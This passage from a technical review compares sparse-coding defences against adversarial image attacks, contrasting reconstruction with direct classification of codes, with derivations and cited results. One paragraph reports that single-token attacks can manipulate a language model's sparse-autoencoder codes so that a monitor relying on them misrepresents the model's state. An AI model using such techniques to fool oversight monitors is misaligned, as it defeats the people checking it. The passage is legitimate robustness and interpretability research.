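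In their experiments, they replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network that takes the components as input. They compared sparse PCA only with ordinary PCA, using handwritten digits and two classes of CIFAR-10 images, under white-box and black-box attacks. Accuracy fell more slowly with sparse PCA as the attacks grew stronger, and clean accuracy remained competitive. The projection is linear and fixed, so it doesn't mask the gradient. For a non-linear classifier, however, the theory gives a general limit on sensitivity, not the exact radii above.

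### Why the guarantees do not protect LCANets

LCANets can fail under white-box attack without contradicting these theorems, because they are unlikely to meet the theorems' conditions. A convolutional layer uses each atom at many neighbouring positions, and a smooth pattern overlaps heavily with a copy of itself one pixel away. Sulam and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions on coherence may be too restrictive for convolutional dictionaries. Natural images also usually need more active atoms than the basis pursuit theorems allow, and the usual attack budgets are larger than the certified radii.

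The certificate for sparse codes also assumes that a linear classifier reads the code, which limits how much a small change in the code can affect the scores. In an LCANet, dozens of further layers may follow the code. Liao and colleagues found that a small remaining perturbation can grow from layer to layer in a deep network, and the same could happen to a small change in the code.

The overlap between atoms may also explain why LCANets do well on corrupted images but badly under attack. Suppose both atoms of the 0.9 pair are active in an 8-by-8 patch, and a perturbation of length 0.1 leaves them both active. If the perturbation is random noise, it typically moves the code by an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.04, because most of the noise matches neither atom. An attacker can move the code by 0.32 by perturbing the patch along the difference between the two atoms. In an ordinary layer with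 the same two atoms, the worst perturbation of this length changes the responses by only 0.14. The inhibition that separates similar atoms therefore more than doubles the largest change an attacker can make to the next layer's input, which could be why a single LCA layer made the speech network easier to attack.

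## Reconstruction and direct use of the code compared

As Teti et al. point out, most sparse front ends before LCANets reconstructed the image and were tested against attackers who knew little or nothing about the sparse coding. LCANets use the code directly and were tested against white-box attacks, so their failure under those attacks doesn't show that leaving out the reconstruction was a mistake. The Sparse Transformation Layer reconstructs the image, and it also failed when the attack took the layer into account.

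Recent work on language models leaves a similar gap. A sparse autoencoder is a network that encodes a model's internal activations as a sparse code. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserts one into a language model, so that the later layers receive activations rebuilt from the code. Attack text computed on the unmodified model then worked less often, especially when the code was very sparse. But the study concentrates on such transferred attacks, so it provides little evidence about attackers who target the modified model directly.

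### What the first layer can respond to

The first step in most classifiers is a set of weighted sums of the input. If the input is a rebuilt image $Da$, where $D$ is the dictionary and $a$ the code, a unit with weights $w$ computes

$$w^\top (Da) = (D^\top w)^\top a$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the code, with weights $D^\top w$. A classifier that receives the rebuilt image is therefore also a classifier on the code, but its first-layer weights on the code must have the form $D^\top w$, whereas a classifier that receives the code directly can use any weights.

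With an overcomplete dictionary, this restriction is severe. Bakiskan and colleagues used 500 atoms for patches of 48 numbers. If a system rebuilt each patch as $Da$, the possible weights $D^\top w$ would fill at most 48 of the 500 dimensions. For a whole CIFAR-10 image, the code has 112,500 entries and the image 3,072 values, so the first layer could respond to less than 3% of the dimensions of the code. (Their own decoders contain non-linear layers, so this limit doesn't apply to them.)

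A dictionary with three atoms in two dimensions shows the effect:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$$

After reconstruction, the weights on the three atoms are $w_1$, $w_2$ and $0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2$. The first two determine the third, so the classifier can't weight $d_3$ independently.

If the dictionary is square and orthonormal, $D^\top w$ can be any list of weights, so the restriction disappears. Marzi and colleagues analysed this case. Their linear classifier received an image rebuilt from the $K$ largest wavelet coefficients, but their results would be the same for a linear classifier that received those coefficients directly. The two designs differ in what they can compute only if the atoms are redundant, although training may favour different solutions even when they are not.

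### Code changes that disappear in the image

Redundant atoms make it possible to change the code without changing the rebuilt image. If $v$ is a change in the code with $Dv = 0$, then

$$D(a + v) = Da$$

and everything after the reconstruction stays the same. A classifier that applies weights $u$ to the code changes its score by $u^\top v$, which can be large.

In the three-atom example, replacing a coefficient of 1 on $d_3$ with 0.6 on $d_1$ and 0.8 on $d_2$ gives the same image. But if a classifier applied to the code has weights $u_3 = 5$ and $u_1 = u_2 = 0$, its score falls from 5 to 0. The score stays the same only if $u_3 = 0.6u_1 + 0.8u_2$, which is the condition that reconstruction imposes.

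An attacker can't always cause such a swap. A deterministic encoder gives the same code for the same image, so the attacker has to change the image. But swapping similar atoms takes a small change to the image. If two atoms have an overlap of 0.99, moving a weight of 1 from one to the other changes the code by an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.41 and the reconstructed image by only 0.14.

For codes that exactly minimise the usual $\ell_1$ objective, there is a limit on how far the rebuilt image can move. While the active atoms $D_S$ stay the same, its derivative with respect to the input is

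$$D_S (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1} D_S^\top$$

This matrix is an orthogonal projection. It keeps the part of a perturbation that the active atoms can express and removes the rest, so the perturbation never gets longer. This also holds for larger perturbations, because the rebuilt image changes continuously when atoms enter or leave the code. Methods that use a hard threshold or a fixed number of atoms don't have this guarantee, because their rebuilt image can jump. The code itself can change by more than the length of the perturbation. In the earlier example of two active atoms with an overlap of 0.9, the perturbation that moved the code by 0.32 would move the rebuilt image by at most 0.1.

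Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found something similar in language models. Researchers often use the entries of a sparse autoencoder's code as signs of what a model is representing. The attacks changed or added a single token (a word or part of a word) to make the code of one text resemble that of an unrelated text, or to switch a chosen entry on or off. In most settings, the attacks could manipulate the code without noticeably affecting the model's own activations. A monitor that relies on the code could therefore misrepresent a model whose internal state has barely changed. The researchers compared the code with the original activations, not with activations rebuilt from the code, so the result only parallels the argument about images.

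### Using or ignoring individual atoms

A classifier on the code can give similar atoms very different weights, which makes it vulnerable to swaps but can also be useful. If an attacker can insert one atom easily and a similar atom is much harder to insert, the classifier can ignore the first and rely on the second. After reconstruction, the weight on each atom is $d_i^\top w$, so two similar atoms must have similar weights unless $w$ is large. Later layers can recover some distinctions between atoms from the reconstructed image, but they cannot distinguish two codes that produce the same image.

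The restriction on the weights doesn't make either design robust. Reconstruction removes any change $v$ to the code for which $Dv = 0$, but an attacker can still perturb the image along the atoms that the code already uses, and the projection preserves that part of the perturbation in full. A classifier on the code isn't necessarily less robust, since it could learn weights $D^\top w$ and behave exactly like one that receives the reconstructed image. Robustness depends on which weights the classifier learns and how strongly they make its output respond to the changes an attacker can make.

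### Sensitivity to harmless distortions

Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, measured how much sparse codes change when an image changes but still shows the same object. They used handwritten digits and a dictionary with 784 atoms, one for each pixel. They considered three kinds of very small change:

- random noise
- a step towards another image, usually of a different digit
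- a slight warp that leaves the digit the same

For warps, steps towards another image and noise, they divided the size of the change in the code by the size of the change in the image. The code responded most to warps and least to noise. A classifier needs to respond less to warps than to steps towards another image, because a warp preserves the class and another image usually doesn't. The hidden layer of a small network trained to recognise digits responded in this way. The pixels have a ratio of 1 for all three changes, so the code's sensitivity to warps comes from the sparse coding. It appeared at all five values of the penalty $\lambda$ they tried, from 0.03 to 3.

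Overlapping atoms explain much of this. If two active atoms have an overlap of $o$, a change along their difference moves the code

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-o}}$$

times as far as the image. In a dictionary of pen strokes, the difference between two similar atoms often looks like a stroke that has moved slightly, so warping a digit changes the image along such differences.

A combination of many atoms can amplify a change more than any pair of them does. The code for one digit used 122 atoms, and the two that overlapped most had an overlap of about 0.6. That pair alone would amplify a change by a factor of about 1.6. But one combination of the active atoms almost cancelled out, and a change along it moved the code 6.33 times as far as the image. A single pair would need an overlap of 0.975 to do this. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* describes the largest overlap between two atoms as determining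 how well sparse coding works, but an estimate based on that overlap would greatly underestimate how sensitive this digit's code is.

The most strongly amplified direction looks like noise, but random noise has little effect on the code. Noise spreads evenly over all 784 dimensions of the image, and changes in 662 of them don't affect this digit's code.

Rebuilding the image would remove this amplification, because the rebuilt image changes no more than the input does, even when the code changes 6.33 times as much. Luther and Seung didn't classify rebuilt images, but they report that the reconstructions closely resembled the originals, so a classifier given the reconstructions would probably do about as well as one given the original pixels.

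### Classification with few labels

Luther and Seung then trained simple classifiers on the codes, using 1 to 3,000 labelled examples per digit. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training example, did worse on codes than on pixels at every number of labels. It could reach 97.5% accuracy on pixels, so the task was easy for this kind of classifier.

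A linear classifier was more accurate on codes than on pixels when it had more than ten labels per digit. With fewer, it was slightly but consistently less accurate on codes across random seeds. Luther and Seung argue that sparse coding makes the classes easier to separate with a linear boundary, but that the classifier needs enough examples to learn to ignore the code's response to distortions. A wide network with random, untrained weights also made the classes easier to separate. It matched or beat the sparse code throughout, and it did no worse than pixels when labels were scarce.

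Here the code was least useful when labels were scarce. This weakens one argument for using it directly, which is that researchers can learn a dictionary without labels, so the code might help most when there are few of them. The evidence comes from simple classifiers on a single dataset, and a deep network might cope better with the distortions.

A much larger study of language models also found little benefit. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers to detect properties of a text from a model's activations. Across 113 tasks, they tested whether adding linear classifiers on sparse codes to a set of standard methods improved the results. They found no meaningful average improvement at any training-set size from 2 to 1,024 examples, or when one class was rare, although they had expected the codes to help most in difficult conditions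 such as having very few examples. The result might not carry over to codes of raw images, because the activations in this study already contained a lot of processed information.

### A reply to the robustness results

Paiton and colleagues reported that attacks needed larger perturbations when a classifier received a code computed by LCA. Luther and Seung give two reasons why this doesn't contradict their results. First, perturbations that fool an ordinary network look like noise, which has little effect on sparse codes. Second, Paiton and colleagues measured the robustness of the classifier's output, not of the code. The output can be stable even if the code isn't, because the classifier may have learned to ignore the unstable part of the code.

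The second reason is more convincing. If a linear classifier gives similar weights to two similar atoms, its output barely changes when one replaces the other in the code. It can learn such weights with enough labels. Reconstruction has much the same effect without labels, as long as the weights applied after it are not too large.

The first reason is incomplete, because Paiton and colleagues attacked each network directly instead of transferring perturbations from an ordinary one. It could still explain part of their result. If an attacker can't use the noise-like perturbations that work on ordinary networks, the remaining ones may have to be larger. But some noise-like directions affect the code strongly, so noise-like perturbations may still have been available.

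Luther and Seung suggest training the dictionary with a penalty on overlapping atoms, as Sulam and colleagues did, but expect this to be less effective for large dictionaries.

### How the design affects the attack

When a purifier rebuilds the image, an attacker can often compute gradients as if the purifier were the identity function. This doesn't work when the classifier receives the code, because the code and the image have different shapes. Bakiskan and colleagues also warn that transfer attacks like theirs, which relied on a copy that reconstructs the image, may be harder to design for other architectures. Leaving out the reconstruction could therefore raise the measured accuracy just by weakening the attack.

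This obstacle is not always serious. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*, Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-18 in which sparse coding layers replace all the convolutional layers. Each layer runs a fixed number of iterations, so an attacker can backpropagate through them. On CIFAR-10, the network had 23.83% accuracy under the strongest random noise in the test, or 33.43% with a tuned penalty. Both versions had less than 0.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

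Hou and colleagues blame the squared reconstruction error in the sparse coding objective, which gives large errors too much influence. They add a term based on absolute errors and combine the new layers with adversarial training. The combination improved on several strong defences from RobustBench, and they also tested it with transfer attacks and BPDA. The gain is on top of adversarial training, so it doesn't show that sparse coding is robust by itself.

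Systems that rebuild the image can fail just as completely. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) uses an autoencoder to correct attacked images, and two white-box attacks reduced its accuracy to almost 0% on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, the classifier without the autoencoder still had more than 90% accuracy on the same attacked images, because the perturbations worked by exploiting the autoencoder. Replacing the autoencoder with a version from earlier in training restored accuracy to 67.59% under one attack and 73.87% under the other, but the attacker hadn't prepared for that change.

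### The nearest experiments

A limited search found no experiment that keeps the dictionary, classifier and attack the same and changes only whether the classifier receives the code or the rebuilt image. For sparse codes, Bakiskan and colleagues' work with two decoders comes closest because the decoders share an encoder, but both systems give the classifier an image-sized array.

Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018) made the nearest comparison for autoencoders in *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*. They attacked handwritten digits using FGSM with a budget of 0.25, which reduced accuracy to 2.55%. Accuracy was 95.96% when a denoising autoencoder rebuilt the digits, and 46.29% when the classifier received 40 numbers from the hidden layer of another autoencoder. The difference may not be due to reconstruction alone, because only the denoising autoencoder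 had trained on attacked digits, and at exactly this budget.

Sahay and colleagues also combined the two by cleaning each digit with the denoising autoencoder and then encoding the result as 80 numbers with a second autoencoder. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.5, accuracy was 96.27% with the encoding and 95.55% without it. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, the averages were 85.10% and 85.30%. After denoising, then, classifying the code instead of the image made little difference to accuracy. However, these codes were compressed rather than sparse, and the attacker didn't know about either autoencoder.

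The derivation above suggests a better test. Researchers could train two copies of a network on the same sparse codes, one with unrestricted first-layer weights and one with first-layer weights of the form $D^\top w$, which makes it equivalent to a network that receives the reconstructed image. Attacking both through the same encoder would isolate the effect of reconstruction.

### Practical differences

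Reconstruction lets a person see exactly what the classifier receives. If the classifier takes the code $a$ instead, one can still compute and view $Da$, but the image won't show a change $v$ to the code when $Dv = 0$, even if that change alters the label. Both designs lose the detail the encoder leaves out. Dibbo and colleagues use this loss to make it harder for attackers to recover private training images from a network.

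The encoder often takes more computation than any other part of both designs. Luther and Seung needed about 200,000 iterations to get codes precise enough for their analysis, though defences normally use much rougher codes. Dibbo and colleagues say that fast approximations add little to the computation needed for training.

The table compares the two designs with the intermediate one, in which a label-trained decoder turns sparse signs into an image-sized array.

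| | Reconstruct-then-classify | Sparse signs and label-trained decoder | Classify-from-code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use with an existing classifier | Works without changes | Can reuse the architecture but not the weights | Needs a new first layer |
| Retraining | Optional, but often raises accuracy | Necessary for decoder and classifier | Necessary |
| Information lost | Detail outside the code, and differences between codes that give the same image | Detail outside the code, and the size of each weight | Detail outside the code |
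| Inspecting the cleaned image | Possible, since it is the classifier's input | Difficult, since the decoder's output need not resemble the image | Possible with a separate reconstruction, which can hide changes in the code |
| Computing cost | Encoding, decoding and classification | Fast encoding, but ten passes per image in the random version | Encoding and classification, with no decoding |
| How the attacker gets a gradient | Identity function, or backpropagation through the encoder | Approximate gradient through the encoder, or transfer from a reconstructing copy | Formula for the active atoms, or backpropagation through the iterations |
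| Result of the strongest test | Failed: about 1% for the Sparse Transformation Layer on ImageNet | Partial success: 37.33% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for the non-random version, below adversarial training | Failed: below 0.2% for the network that Hou and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
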